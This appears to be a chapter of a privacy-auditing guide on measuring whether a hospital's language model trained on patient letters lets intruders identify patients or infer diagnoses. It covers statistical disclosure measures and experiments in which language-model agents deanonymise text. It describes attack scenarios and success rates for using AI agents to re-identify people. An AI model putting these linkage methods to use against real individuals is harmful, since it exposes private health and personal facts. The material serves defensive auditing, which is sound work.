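The test in EU law is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". According to the EDPB, a method doesn't count if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because the method is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is against the law. An illegal method is excluded only if the law really stops people from using it, so the publisher has to include the method if there is evidence that the ban is poorly enforced or that others have broken it in similar cases. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal ban, although it can support technical protections.

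The publisher applies this test separately to each party who might receive the data, so the same file can be anonymous for one and personal data for another. When the EU's highest court had to decide whether a press release identified someone, it considered what an investigative journalist could find out, which is more than an ordinary reader could, because press releases are meant for journalists. The EDPB lists possible parties, including friends, colleagues, rogue employees, unethical companies, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, and the publisher picks those that fit the case.

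A party's means include help from others. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company finds that a technique would identify people in data it wants to share. Its business partner could not use the technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so it counts among the partner's means.

In another example, a research institute keeps a table of patient data under strong security. The institute assumes the table might still leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach people who know the patients personally, so it does not consider them as possible intruders. That may be reasonable for a secured table, but not for a model on a public website, where a patient's friends and colleagues have the same access as everyone else.

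### What capable models change

Agencies used to face two kinds of intruder, each limited in a different way. Pannekoek and Willenborg, who edited the Statistics Netherlands volume, observed that a person matching records from memory is slower than a computer but more flexible. Flexibility mattered because databases rarely describe people in the same terms. Elliot and colleagues needed special software and a hand-built diagram of categories to compare how different forms record employment status.

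A language model with web access can quickly match details that nobody has sorted into common categories, such as "treats horses and farm animals" in a letter and "vet" on a practice's website. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind still needed a lot of manual work, even when a language model extracted the personal details, whereas their agent worked alone. They had removed personal web addresses, account names and code repositories from the data, but left in employers, interests and the names of people the target knew. The experiments cost less than $2,000 in total.

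The EDPB similarly concludes in its draft guidelines that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from running existing techniques, many of which work on ordinary computers. The remaining difficulty is often gathering outside information from many places, and the EDPB expects AI, especially agents, to make this cheaper too, at least where the sources are public. It gives no figures, so this is a judgement about the likely trend, but the experiments with forum users support it.

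Skill separates the neighbour from the specialist less than it once did, because an ordinary person can rent most of the specialist's ability for a few dollars. The neighbour's personal knowledge, a large private database and unrestricted access to the hospital's model are harder to obtain, so the auditor most needs to record which of these each intruder has.

### A scenario sheet for the hospital

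An audit involves two models, the hospital's own and the one the intruder uses to attack it, so the sheet needs an entry for each. For the hospital's model, the main entry is the kind of access the intruder has. In a chat window, the intruder types prompts by hand, and the hospital can limit and log them. A programming interface lets the intruder's software send thousands of prompts, and may also return the probability the model assigns to each token. An intruder who has downloaded the weights (the model's parameters) can query the model without limit and train it further without the hospital seeing any of this activity.

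The sheet should list the attacking model's exact version and date, whether the model can search the web, and how much the intruder can spend. It should also include what the intruder would count as success, because this determines what the audit has to measure.

The entries below are invented, like the rest of the case. The colleague is someone who works with one of the patients.

| | Colleague | Data broker | Journalist |
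|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn why a workmate has been off sick | Add diagnoses to a file of named people | Show that the model exposes patients |
| Target | One chosen person | As many residents as possible | Any patient |
| Access to the hospital's model | Chat window | Downloaded weights | Programming interface |
| Outside data | Her age, job, family and dates of absence | Names, ages, addresses and purchases of 600,000 residents | Newspaper archives, public records, interviews |
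| Attacking model | Ordinary chatbot with web search | Several models, run automatically, with web search | Best commercial agent on sale, with web search |
| Query budget | 100 prompts | 5 million prompts | 20,000 prompts |
| Knows the target was in the data? | Knows she is a patient (20%) | No (2%) | Not at first, but can ask |
| Success | A diagnosis believable enough to act on | Diagnoses better than the broker can already guess, and a way to tell which to trust | One confirmed patient |
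| Easier route | Ask her or mutual friends | Guess from purchases | Find a patient willing to talk |

The colleague is a "nosy neighbour" with access to a chatbot. A hundred prompts are too few to search the model at random, but the colleague can include everything they know about the target in each one, for example that she is a 41-year-old vet with two children who has been off work since March. The audit should therefore test prompts with this much detail, even though a stranger could not write them. The colleague's existing knowledge does not make a leak harmless, since the vet may have told nobody at work what is wrong.

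If patients are spread evenly through the region, about 12,000 of the 600,000 people in the broker's file have letters in the training data. The broker doesn't know which ones, and can already guess some diagnoses from what people buy, so the audit has to measure what the model adds to those guesses. The broker could also get the model to reproduce letters and then work out which patients they describe. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, identifying the patients in 1,000 letters would cost $1,000 to $4,000, plus the cost of extracting the letters.

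The journalist will look for the most unusual output and ignore the rest, so the average risk across 20,000 patients is almost irrelevant. A single letter about a woman with a rare muscle disease who runs a riding school would be enough. If the match is doubtful, the journalist can also telephone her and ask, which settles the question when software and the broker's file cannot.

The access row depends on what the hospital decides to release. If it publishes the weights, the colleague can use the model too, perhaps through a website that hosts a copy, and every column has to allow for unlimited prompts. If it admits only approved researchers, the broker is largely excluded. The sheet would then need columns for a researcher who recognises a patient by accident and another who carries results out. The hospital should fill in a separate sheet for each option it is considering.

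### How long a result lasts

Suppose the auditors take the role of the colleague, target 50 patients and learn nothing about any of them. They have shown that the attack failed with a chatbot from a certain date, 100 prompts and the facts the colleague had about each patient. The result is very little evidence about the broker, who has 50,000 times as many prompts. It may not hold for the colleague next year either, when the same subscription will probably include a more capable model.

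The outside information available to an intruder also changes. The ICO describes a public authority that answered a researcher's yearly request for statistics about a programme three times and refused the fourth. By then the programme had shrunk, an incident had given people a reason to identify participants, and press reports had made them easier to identify. The ICO tells organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear, when the purpose of the data changes, and before they give access to new recipients. For a language model, the release of a much stronger attacking model should count as a new attack.

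The EDPB recommends a safety margin, so that the assessment still holds if intruders become somewhat more capable. The hospital could test what the colleague could do with ten times the budget, an extra fact they probably don't know, or the best agent on sale instead of an ordinary chatbot. If a small change of this kind makes a failed attack succeed, the original result was too fragile to rely on.

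The margin needed depends on whether the hospital can still respond if the model later proves easier to attack. A hospital that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and restrict access if attacks start to succeed. Once people have downloaded the weights, the hospital can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model. The scenario for a downloadable model therefore has to include an intruder several years from now, with tools the auditors cannot yet try.

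## Measuring the risk that a person is identified

Once a scenario specifies what an intruder knows, the auditor can work out how likely the intruder is to identify the right person. Agencies do this by counting how many people share the details the intruder could use. Counting works well for a file with a few columns but badly for a letter, so researchers who study text usually rank the possible people instead.

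An intruder can link a patient's letter to a name only if the model the hospital releases reproduces enough of the letter. Measuring how often that happens is a separate task. For this step, the auditor can make the worst-case assumption that the model could reproduce any letter, and ask whom an intruder could identify from it.

### Counting the people who fit

Suppose the key variables are age, job and town. For a given combination of these, statisticians write f for the number of matching records in the file and F for the number of matching people in the whole population. If the hospital's file has one 41-year-old vet from a particular town, and five such people live in the region, then f is 1 and F is 5. An intruder with a complete register of the region can narrow the record down to five people but has no reason to prefer any of them, so the chance of picking the right one is 1/F, or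 20%.

That figure assumes the intruder doesn't know who is in the file. Li, Li and Krenzke (2026) warn about this assumption in risk estimates of this kind in *Issues in Estimating Reidentification Risk Using Log-Linear Models in Complex Survey Samples*. If the vet's colleague knows that her letters were in the training data, the other four people are no longer candidates and the match is certain. The chance of a correct match is then 1/f, regardless of F.

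The colleague on the scenario sheet knows slightly less, only that the vet is one of the hospital group's 100,000 patients. Of the 980,000 residents outside the file, 80,000 are also patients, so each of the other four people has about an 8.2% chance of being one. Before learning that the vet is a patient, the colleague would give her a 20% chance of being the person in the file and an 80% chance of being one of the other four. Afterwards, the chance that the record is hers is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.082), or about 75%, although the release is the same as in the other two cases.

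k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002, guards against the intruder who knows that the target is in the file. A file is k-anonymous if at least k records share every combination of key variables that occurs in it. If k is 5, this intruder still faces five or more matching records and has at most a 20% chance of picking the right one. The hospital would have to merge ages, jobs and towns into broader categories until the vet had four companions. Even then, she would have no protection against attribute disclosure if all five had epilepsy.

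### One record and the whole file

Agencies calculate 1/F for individual records to find the ones that need treatment. To decide whether a file is fit for release, or to compare two versions of it, they also need a figure for the whole file. Rinott and Shlomo (2007), in *A smoothing model for sample disclosure risk estimation*, define two common ones, both restricted to sample uniques:

- τ₁ is the number of sample uniques that are also population uniques.
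- τ₂ is the sum of 1/F over all sample uniques. It is the number of correct matches to expect if an intruder guesses one person for each of these records.

Suppose 4,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients are sample uniques. For 100 of them F is 1, for 900 it is 5 and for 3,000 it is 50. Then τ₁ is 100, or 2.5% of the sample uniques. τ₂ is 100 + 180 + 60 = 340, so an intruder who guessed a name for each of the 4,000 would be right 8.5% of the time.

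The data broker would more likely start from a list of residents and look for records that match. Across the region, 100 + 4,500 + 150,000 = 154,600 people match one of these unique records, but only 4,000 of them are the person the record describes, so a match found this way is correct 2.6% of the time. A complete register still identifies 100 patients with certainty, even though both averages look reassuring.

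According to *Microdata*, a sample unique is more likely to be a population unique if it is a "special unique", meaning a record that is unique on all the key variables and also on a smaller subset of them. For example, a 16-year-old widower stands out by age and marital status alone. Another patient may be unique only because the file happens to contain nobody else with the same age, job, town and number of children.

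### Estimating F from the file alone

The hospital can count f but usually has no register from which to count F. If it needs only an average, there is a simple formula by the statisticians Chris Skinner and Mark Elliot, which *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (2014) sets out. It estimates the chance that a match with a unique record is correct:

θ = n₁π / (n₁π + 2(1 − π)n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of sample uniques, n₂ is the number of combinations that exactly two records share, and π is the fraction of the population in the file. The number of pairs indicates how often a second person has the same combination, which helps estimate how many more such people are outside the file. With 4,000 uniques, 1,500 pairs and a 2% sample, θ is 80 / (80 + 2,940), or 2.6%, the same as the broker's success rate above.

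Estimating the risk for one patient takes a model. The standard approach is in Skinner and Shlomo, in *Assessing Identification Risk in Survey Microdata using Log-linear Models*. They assume that the number of people with each combination follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, around an expected number λ. They also assume that everyone has the same chance π of being in the file. The number of people outside the file with the same combination then has an expected value of μ = (1 − π)λ. For a sample unique, this gives:

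chance of being a population unique = e^(−μ)

expected value of 1/F = (1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

If the model gives an expected count of four other people like the vet outside the file, the chance that she is a population unique is 1.8% and her expected match probability is 24.5%. The match probability is a little above 1/5 because the actual count may be below four. For a lighthouse keeper with an expected count of only 0.1, the figures are 90% and 95%.

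A single record gives very little information about λ, so Skinner and Shlomo estimate it from the rest of the file with a log-linear model. The simplest version predicts how common a combination is from how common its parts are: how many patients are 41, how many are vets, and how many live in the town. A more complex version also accounts for pairs of traits that tend to occur together, such as being a vet and living in a farming town.

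The agencies' software package μ-ARGUS offers a simpler method that uses only a record's own sampling weight, the number of people it represents. Applied to the hospital's 2% sample with equal weights, it would give every sample unique the same expected match probability of 8%, whether the patient is a lighthouse keeper or a shop assistant. Rinott and Shlomo object that this ignores the information in the other records, and suggest looking at similar combinations. If the file has no vets aged 39, 40, 42 or 43 in the town, a 41-year-old vet there is more likely to be rare.

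Skinner and Shlomo tested their method on 2001 UK census data for a region of 944,793 people, where they could count F directly. Six key variables, including age in single years and ethnicity, gave 412,080 possible combinations. A model that treated the variables as unrelated always overestimated the risk, and one that allowed for every three-way relationship always underestimated it. Models of intermediate complexity estimated it well. In a 1% sample with 2,304 sample uniques, the four models they chose gave similar estimates, of about 148 population uniques and 336 expected correct matches.

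The estimates for individuals were less reliable. They had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true values of 1/F, but many population uniques didn't receive high scores. A hospital could therefore trust the total more than a low score for a particular patient.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of being in the file also fits hospital patients poorly. Li and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They treated a survey of people with American doctorates as a whole population and drew samples from it 1,000 times. In one version, groups had very different chances of selection, but the analysis used a single overall rate. The model passed the standard check in over a quarter of the samples, even though it underestimated the number of population uniques in those samples by 60% to 80%. They caution that their artificial population had an unusual number of empty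 combinations, so the size of the error may not apply to other populations.

The hospital could still underestimate the risk by using the overall rate of 2%. If it treats almost every patient in the region with a certain rare muscle disease, a woman who is unique among its patients with that disease is almost certainly unique in the region. Using the 2% rate, the hospital would wrongly estimate that dozens of others like her exist outside the file.

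### Why the count fails on text

A letter has no fixed columns, and it mentions far more than six facts. Twenty true-or-false clues about a person give 1,048,576 possible combinations, more than the region's population. If the auditor treats every detail as a key variable, nearly every letter has an f of 1 and an F of 1, so the match probability is 100% for almost everyone. The auditor then can't use it to distinguish the risk to the woman who runs a riding school from the risk to a man whose letter records a sore knee and his blood pressure.

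Making the letters k-anonymous would mean deleting details until each letter was identical to several others, and little of medical use would remain. The models for estimating F also fail. Li and colleagues use a rule of thumb of at least 0.01 records per combination on average, because the calculation may have no solution in emptier tables. With 20,000 patients, 21 true-or-false clues are enough to bring the average below 0.01.

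A letter can be unique without being identifiable. The man's exact blood pressure may distinguish his letter from all the others, but no outsider knows it. Separating such details from the ones an intruder could know would take far too long to do by hand for 20,000 patients.

The count also requires the file and the intruder's information to describe people in the same terms. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) point out that text can express the same fact in many ways, so nobody can draw up a consistent list of key variables for text.

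Agencies have faced a milder form of this problem with business data, where two sources rarely give exactly the same turnover for a firm. They use record linkage, which *Microdata* describes as linking each protected record to the most similar original record and measuring how many links are correct. The experiments on text do much the same, using language models to judge similarity.

### Letting a model find the clues

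A language model can read a letter and pick out the details that an outsider might know. The auditor can then count the people who fit all of them to get a rough estimate of F. Suppose a letter describes a woman in her forties who runs a riding school. If three women in the region run riding schools and only one is in her forties, the letter comes close to identifying her. But a single wrong detail can exclude the right person from the count. Ranking everyone by how well they fit is safer, because a wrong detail only lowers her rank.

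Xin and colleagues tested how well this kind of matching works after software has cleaned the text. They used real conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from American medical exam questions. For each original text, they took three random facts and reworded them to imitate what an outsider might know, then searched the cleaned texts for the best match.

With no cleaning, the search found the right patient description 92% of the time. After a commercial Microsoft Azure tool removed personal identifiers, the search still succeeded 79% of the time. The most protective of the four cleaning methods, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the text, lowered this to 54%. For the conversations, the figures were 97%, 82% and 65%.

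The search's success also depended on the kind of fact used. On text cleaned with the Azure tool, it succeeded 62% of the time with the first three facts in a patient description (typically age, sex and main complaint) and 82% of the time with the last three (often laboratory results). A colleague is much more likely to know the first kind, so 62% is the better guide to the risk from a colleague, while 82% fits someone with access to other medical records.

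All these searches were run on sets of texts that included the right one. In the agencies' terms, the experiment assumed an intruder who knows that the target is in the file, so its results should be compared with 1/f. Comparing them with 1/F would overstate the risk of cleaned text relative to a survey file, because part of the difference would come from the intruder's knowledge.

Xin and colleagues also report that 74% of the original information remained available after cleaning with the Azure tool, compared with 85% on the same measure for uncleaned text. Much of what remained was the medical content that makes a description worth releasing. The 74% figure is good evidence that removing identifiers leaves most of a text's meaning intact, but it doesn't measure the share of patients whom someone could identify.

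They then tried replacing the texts with synthetic ones from GPT-2, a small language model, trained with differential privacy. Even a very loose setting, with an epsilon of 1,024, cut the remaining information to 10%. But given these synthetic texts, another model answered only 42% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44% when it had no patient description. A newer generator might do better, so this result is stronger evidence of GPT-2's limits than of how much accuracy must be lost to differential privacy.

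### Searching among thousands of people

In the tests described earlier, Lermen and colleagues used an agent with web search, which makes it hard to know how many people the agent was choosing from. They therefore ran larger experiments with fixed lists of candidates. In these experiments, precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker finds. An attacker can raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall.

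The largest test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on the Hacker News forum, after a language model had removed names, links and other direct identifiers. At 99% precision, the attack found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%.

Adding candidates gave people only modest protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. Extending the trend to a million, the size of the hospital's region, gives about 45%. This projection goes well beyond the data, which came from forum users with LinkedIn profiles rather than patients. Still, it suggests that the hospital shouldn't rely on the region's size to keep people from being identified.

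The amount of text mattered more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialist ones, then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient with twenty letters is probably much easier to identify than a patient with one, so the hospital should report the risk for each separately.

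Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, partly because two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would, but argue that a cautious attacker would have no reason to make more false matches elsewhere. Even if that holds, precision still depends on how many targets have a match to find. They give the relationship as:

precision = pT / (pT + pM + (1 − p)U)

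Here p is the share of targets who have a true match. Of those targets, the attack matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong record. U is the share of targets without a true match for whom the attack still gives an answer.

Suppose an attack on the hospital's letters has a T of 50%, an M of 1% and a U of 1%. For an intruder who tries residents at random, p is 2%, and the formula gives a precision of 50%. If the intruder tries only people known to be the hospital's patients, p is 20% and precision rises to 91%. The same effect raised the vet's match probability from 20% to 75%, so an audit that uses ranking instead of counting still needs to state what the intruder knows about the file.

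A low p doesn't make the attack harmless, because the attacker can keep precision high by answering less often. In a test with 10,000 candidate Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% precision.

### A list of people who remain plausible

Success rates like these describe a whole collection, whereas 1/F gives the hospital a figure for each patient. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, offer a replacement for F on text. For each text, their audit produces an ambiguity set, a list of the people who remain plausible after a specified attack. The method builds the list to include the true person with a probability that the auditor chooses, such as 90%. It has five steps:

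1. The auditor specifies the attacker: the list of candidates, what the attacker knows about each one, and the tools used.
2. The auditor runs the attack on a calibration set, a group of texts whose subjects the auditor knows. For each text, the attack gives every candidate a probability. If the attacking model doesn't supply probabilities, the auditor makes it choose repeatedly and uses the share of choices that each candidate receives.
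3. For each calibration text, the auditor starts with the most probable candidate and adds up the probabilities down to and including the true person. The total is that text's score.
4. The auditor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a threshold. With n texts and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 letters and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th.
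5. For a new text, the auditor again adds up the probabilities from the top. The ambiguity set holds every candidate whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the hospital's threshold is 0.80, and for a new letter the four most probable patients have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08. The running totals are 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.83, so the set contains the first three patients.

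If the new letter comes from the same source as the 99 calibration letters, its score is equally likely to take any position when all 100 scores are ranked. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set includes the true patient. This guarantee holds even if the attacker's probabilities are badly wrong, because the same errors affect the calibration scores. The hospital is well placed to use the method because it knows whom every letter is about.

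An auditor should be careful with empty sets, because a letter with an empty set may be among the easiest to identify. If the attacker gives one patient a probability of 0.95, the first running total is already above 0.80 and the set holds nobody. Huang and colleagues also turn set size into a leakage score, one divided by the number of people in the set, and they count an empty set as one person when calculating it.

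The true person may also be missing from the attacker's candidates. If this happens with probability ρ, the set includes the true person with a probability of at least (1 − ρ)(1 − α). The data broker's file covers 600,000 of the region's million people. If patients are as likely as anyone else to be in it, ρ is 40%, and the guaranteed minimum falls from a nominal 90% to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Huang and colleagues saw this effect when they kept only the 50 best candidates for descriptions of fictional people. The true person was missing 16% of the time, and coverage, the share of sets that included the true person, fell to 84%. With 200 candidates, the true person was never missing and coverage was 97%.

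### What the ambiguity sets showed

Huang and colleagues tested the method on several collections of text. The table shows some of their results for a target coverage of 95%. "First guess correct" is how often the attacker's most probable candidate was correct.

| Released text | Candidates | Attacker's information or tools | First guess correct | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | 1,268 | Basic case data only | 5.2% | 1,268 |
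| Court records | 1,268 | Keywords from each case | 97.3% | 1 |
| Court records, indirect identifiers masked | 1,268 | Keywords from each case | 87.2% | 4 |
| Short biographies | 1,000 | Profiles, matched by wording | 36.2% | 264 |
| Short biographies | 1,000 | The same, plus clues found by the Llama model | 42.0% | 189 |
| Descriptions of famous people | About 400 | Profiles, matched by wording | 47.0% | 120 |
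| Descriptions of famous people | About 400 | The same, plus clues found by the Llama model | 51.0% | 90 |

Coverage in these tests was mostly close to the target, ranging from 93% to 99%. For the court records, the attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's information. With only basic case data, the attack left every candidate plausible, but with keywords it usually left only one. Narrowing the candidates this far was easy because the keywords came from the same cases. Huang and colleagues included the keyword test partly to check that the method would flag an obvious leak.

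The confidence level also changes the size of the sets. For the court records with masked identifiers, the median set had 19 people at 99% confidence, 4 at 95% and 1 at 90%. A hospital could make the same letters look safer by raising the confidence level, so it should choose the level before it sees the results.

Using a language model to find the clues helped the attacker only sometimes. Llama's clues cut the median set for biographies from 264 people to 189, while Qwen's left it at 265. On the court records with keywords, clues weakened the attack. The first guess was correct 71.5% of the time instead of 97.3%, and the median set grew from 1 person to 20. A short list of clues leaves out wording that a search through the full text can use, so the auditor should try both methods.

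For descriptions of fictional and slightly famous people, every published figure is the same with clues from GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, as without clues. The clues apparently had no effect on the ranking, so the comparison shows little about what a strong model could add. The attacks also ranked candidates mainly by word overlap with the text, a much cruder method than the reasoning in the experiments by Lermen and colleagues. The large sets are therefore weak evidence that similar text would withstand a capable attacker.

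### Limits of the guarantee

Huang and colleagues compare ambiguity sets with k-anonymity. They suggest that a publisher could hold back or edit texts whose sets are smaller than some minimum, much as existing guidance sets numerical limits on risk. But the people in an ambiguity set can have very different probabilities, whereas the matching records in a k-anonymous file look the same to the intruder. For the biographies, the attacker's first guess was correct more than a third of the time, although the median set contained 264 people and would imply a risk of 1 in 264 if everyone in it were equally likely.

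The sets were so large because they had to include the true person in 95% of cases, including those where the attack went badly wrong. A large set therefore doesn't show that a patient is safe. The hospital needs to report both the size of the sets and how often the first guess is correct. Huang and colleagues warn that their leakage score is not a probability of identification.

Coverage is also an average over all texts. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 letters at 95% confidence, and 50 of them have a set of just one person. All 50 sets could name the wrong patient, and the method would still meet its target if the other 950 included the right one. All 50 could also be correct. The journalist would look for these 50 letters. The hospital can't tell from the overall guarantee which case it is in, but it can find out by checking each of the 50 against its own records.

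The guarantee also applies only to the attacker and the kind of text used in calibration. When Huang and colleagues calibrated an attack on blog authors with ten known posts per author and then ran it with only one, coverage fell from 94.0% to 83.5%. A stronger attack is a bigger concern for the hospital. If a better model ranks the right patient higher, the old sets may still include the patient as often as promised, but they will be larger than they should be. A letter that had 40 plausible patients in last year's audit might have three in this year's, and the hospital would find out only by running the new attack and calibrating again.

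## Measuring inference of private attributes from text

The colleague on the scenario sheet already knows who the vet is and only wants to know what is wrong with her, so match probabilities and ambiguity sets don't measure the vet's main risk. This risk is called attribute disclosure, and agencies have separate rules for it. They developed these rules first for tables, then for microdata, and more recently for synthetic data, which has the most in common with a language model.

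### Totals that give away one firm's figure

Suppose a table gives the total turnover of the mining firms in a region. If the region has only one firm, the total is that firm's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Agencies therefore set a minimum count, usually three firms, and suppress any total based on fewer.

A minimum count prevents exact disclosure but still allows close estimates, so agencies also check how much of the total comes from the largest firms. Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the n largest firms account for more than k% of it. Hundepool and colleagues give an example where this rule fails. The total is 100,000, and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. With n = 1 and k = 90, the total passes because the largest firm accounts for only 50% of it. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude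 that the largest has a turnover of at most 51,000, which is 2% too high.

The p% rule checks for this directly. If X is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the total contribution of all the other firms. The second firm can't separate this remainder from the largest firm's turnover, so a bigger remainder gives more protection. Suppose the total is 100 and the two largest firms contribute 60 and 35, which leaves 5. If p is 10, the remainder has to be at least 6, so the agency suppresses the total. If the agency had published it, the second firm could have subtracted its own 35 and estimated the largest firm's turnover at 65, when the true figure is 60.

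An auditor can borrow from these rules the ideas that a close estimate can be a disclosure and that the intruder may have inside knowledge. If a patient drinks 50 units of alcohol a week and a model estimates 48, the error hardly protects her. But the auditor can't use the rules' calculation, because it requires a list of who contributed how much to the published figure, and nobody can draw up such a list for a model's answer.

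### Groups whose members share a diagnosis

A minimum count of three doesn't protect the six men over 85 who all have dementia. Similarly, a 5-anonymous microdata file doesn't hide the vet's diagnosis if all five patients in her group have epilepsy.

The usual remedy is l-diversity, which requires every group of records with the same key variables to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. If four of the five patients have epilepsy and one has migraine, the group is 2-diverse. The intruder is no longer certain, but can still be 80% sure that the vet has epilepsy. The values may also be too similar to protect anyone. If the five patients have five different cancers, the group is 5-diverse, but the intruder still learns that the vet has cancer.

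### Three measures for synthetic data

To make synthetic data, an agency fits a statistical model to real records and publishes artificial ones generated from it. No artificial record belongs to a real person, but patterns in the records may still reveal facts about people in the original file. Auditors have the same concern about language models. Raab (2024), in *Privacy risk from synthetic data*, describes an intruder who knows someone's key variables, looks them up in the synthetic file as if it were real, and reads off the sensitive value.

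The differential correct attribution probability (DCAP), which Mark Elliot proposed, is the average success of that intruder. For each real person, the auditor finds the synthetic records with the same key variables and works out what share of them have the person's true value. A patient with epilepsy who matches ten synthetic records, seven of them with epilepsy, scores 0.7. Someone with no match scores zero. With N people in the original data:

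DCAP = (1 / N) × Σ (matching records with the true value / all matching records)

The software that Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024) describe in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* also calculates a baseline, the success rate of someone who knows only the overall frequencies and guesses in proportion to them. If 10% of patients have epilepsy, this baseline is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. That is too easy to beat, since always guessing "no epilepsy" would be right 90% of the time.

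DCAP gives credit for weak guesses that an intruder would have no reason to trust. Raab and colleagues prefer a stricter measure called DiSCO, short for "disclosive in synthetic, correct in original". It counts a person only if all the matching synthetic records agree and are right:

DiSCO = (1 / N) × (people whose matching records all show the same value, and it is the true one)

Raab and colleagues tested this on 5,000 records from a Polish survey. The intruder knew each person's sex, age, region and size of town, and tried to infer their depression score. In the first of five synthetic files, 64.9% of people matched at least one record on those four attributes. For 34.2% of people, all the matching records had the same depression score, and for 9.5% that shared score was correct. DCAP was about 16%.

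By these figures, an intruder who trusted every unanimous answer would have been right only 28% of the time (9.5 out of 34.2). A related measure, TCAP, is this success rate. The same file can therefore look three times as risky under TCAP as under DiSCO, because TCAP divides by the number of answers the intruder would trust, while DiSCO divides by the number of people in the file.

DiSCO can overstate risk when most people share the same value. It gave a risk of 52% for whether people intended to work abroad, but 89% of respondents had answered no, and those answers made up 95% of the apparent disclosures. Raab found that the figure fell to 2.5% when "no" answers weren't counted as disclosures. DiSCO also leaves out cases in which nine of ten matching records agree, although most intruders would find that convincing.

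Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, give the intruder machine learning. The auditor trains a predictive model on the synthetic data alone and applies it to real people's key variables. For each person, g is the probability the model gives to the true value, and b is the share of the original data with that value. The person's gain is:

r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

A gain of 0 means the probability the model gave the true answer was no higher than that answer's overall frequency, and 1 means the model was certain and right. RAPID is the share of people whose gain exceeds a threshold, by default 0.3. For example, if 60% of people are healthy and the model gives three healthy people probabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55 of being healthy, their gains are 0.25, 0.625 and −0.125, so only the second person counts as at risk. For amounts such as income, RAPID counts predictions within 10% of the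 true value, without adjusting for how easy they were to guess.

On American census data for 32,561 people, with income above $50,000 as the secret, RAPID was about 72% at the default threshold and under 5% at a threshold of 0.9. Templ and colleagues attribute the high figure to education, occupation and hours worked, which predict income well. The main objection to RAPID is that its baseline uses none of those facts, so it counts ordinary statistical prediction as risk. This is deliberate, because Templ and colleagues want to know how often an attacker could be confidently right, whatever the reason.

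RAPID can also count people about whom the attacker is not confident. If 1% of patients have a disease and the model gives one of them a 32% chance of having it, that patient's gain is 0.31, even though "no disease" is still more probable.

| Measure | What it counts | Baseline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAP | Average share of matching records that have the true value | Guessing in proportion to overall frequencies | Whether the intruder could tell good guesses from bad |
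| DiSCO | People whose matching records all agree and are right | None built in, though the software flags common values | Guesses that are nearly certain, and unanimous answers that are wrong |
| RAPID | People whose true value gets a much higher probability than its overall frequency | Overall frequency of the true value | What key variables predict anyway, and confident answers that are wrong |

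### Attacks that answer only when confident

An attack may do badly on most people and almost perfectly on a few. Francis and Wagner cite a well-known attack on Netflix ratings that produced high-confidence guesses for only 2 of 50 people, and one on online course records that produced confident guesses for 3 of 135. A measure that requires a guess about everyone hides the few good guesses among the many bad ones.

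They therefore let the attack abstain. The attack ranks its guesses by confidence, and the auditor computes precision and coverage at several thresholds. Coverage is the share of targets for whom the attack gives an answer. (Francis and Wagner call it recall, but Lermen and colleagues use that word differently.) The baseline, which uses the raw data about everyone else, can also abstain.

To compare an attack with high precision and low coverage against one with the reverse, they combine precision P and coverage R into a single score:

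score = P × (1 − (log R / log 0.0001)³)

For coverage of 0.0001 or less, the score is the coverage. The auditor takes the best attack score and the best baseline score, and calculates (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline). Francis and Wagner treat a result below 0.5 as safe and send anything higher for closer examination.

They compared the new method with an older one, in which the attack must answer for everyone and the baseline comes from protected data. The test used nine datasets, protected by swapping values between records, and 8,883 combinations of known and secret attributes. When 80% of values were swapped, every attack counted as safe under both methods. At 20%, about a quarter of the attacks counted as safe under the older method but not under the new one. Keeping the new baseline but ignoring coverage still changed the verdict on 17% of attacks. The experiment shows that letting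 the attack abstain can decide whether a release passes, but it has no independent record of harm, so it can't prove that the new verdicts are right.

The combined score is harder to defend for a hospital. Francis and Wagner would still call data strongly anonymous if precision rose from a baseline of 10% to 92% at a coverage of one in a thousand, because few attackers would bother with such poor odds. But one in a thousand of the hospital's patients is 20 people, and the journalist needs only one, so the hospital should report precision and coverage separately.

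### What language models infer from people's writing

All these measures need identifying details arranged in columns, but a language model can infer private facts directly from ordinary text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions shopping before the sunset prayer, and remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. These details suggest that the writer is in Doha and about 28 to 33 years old, though the text states neither a city nor an age.

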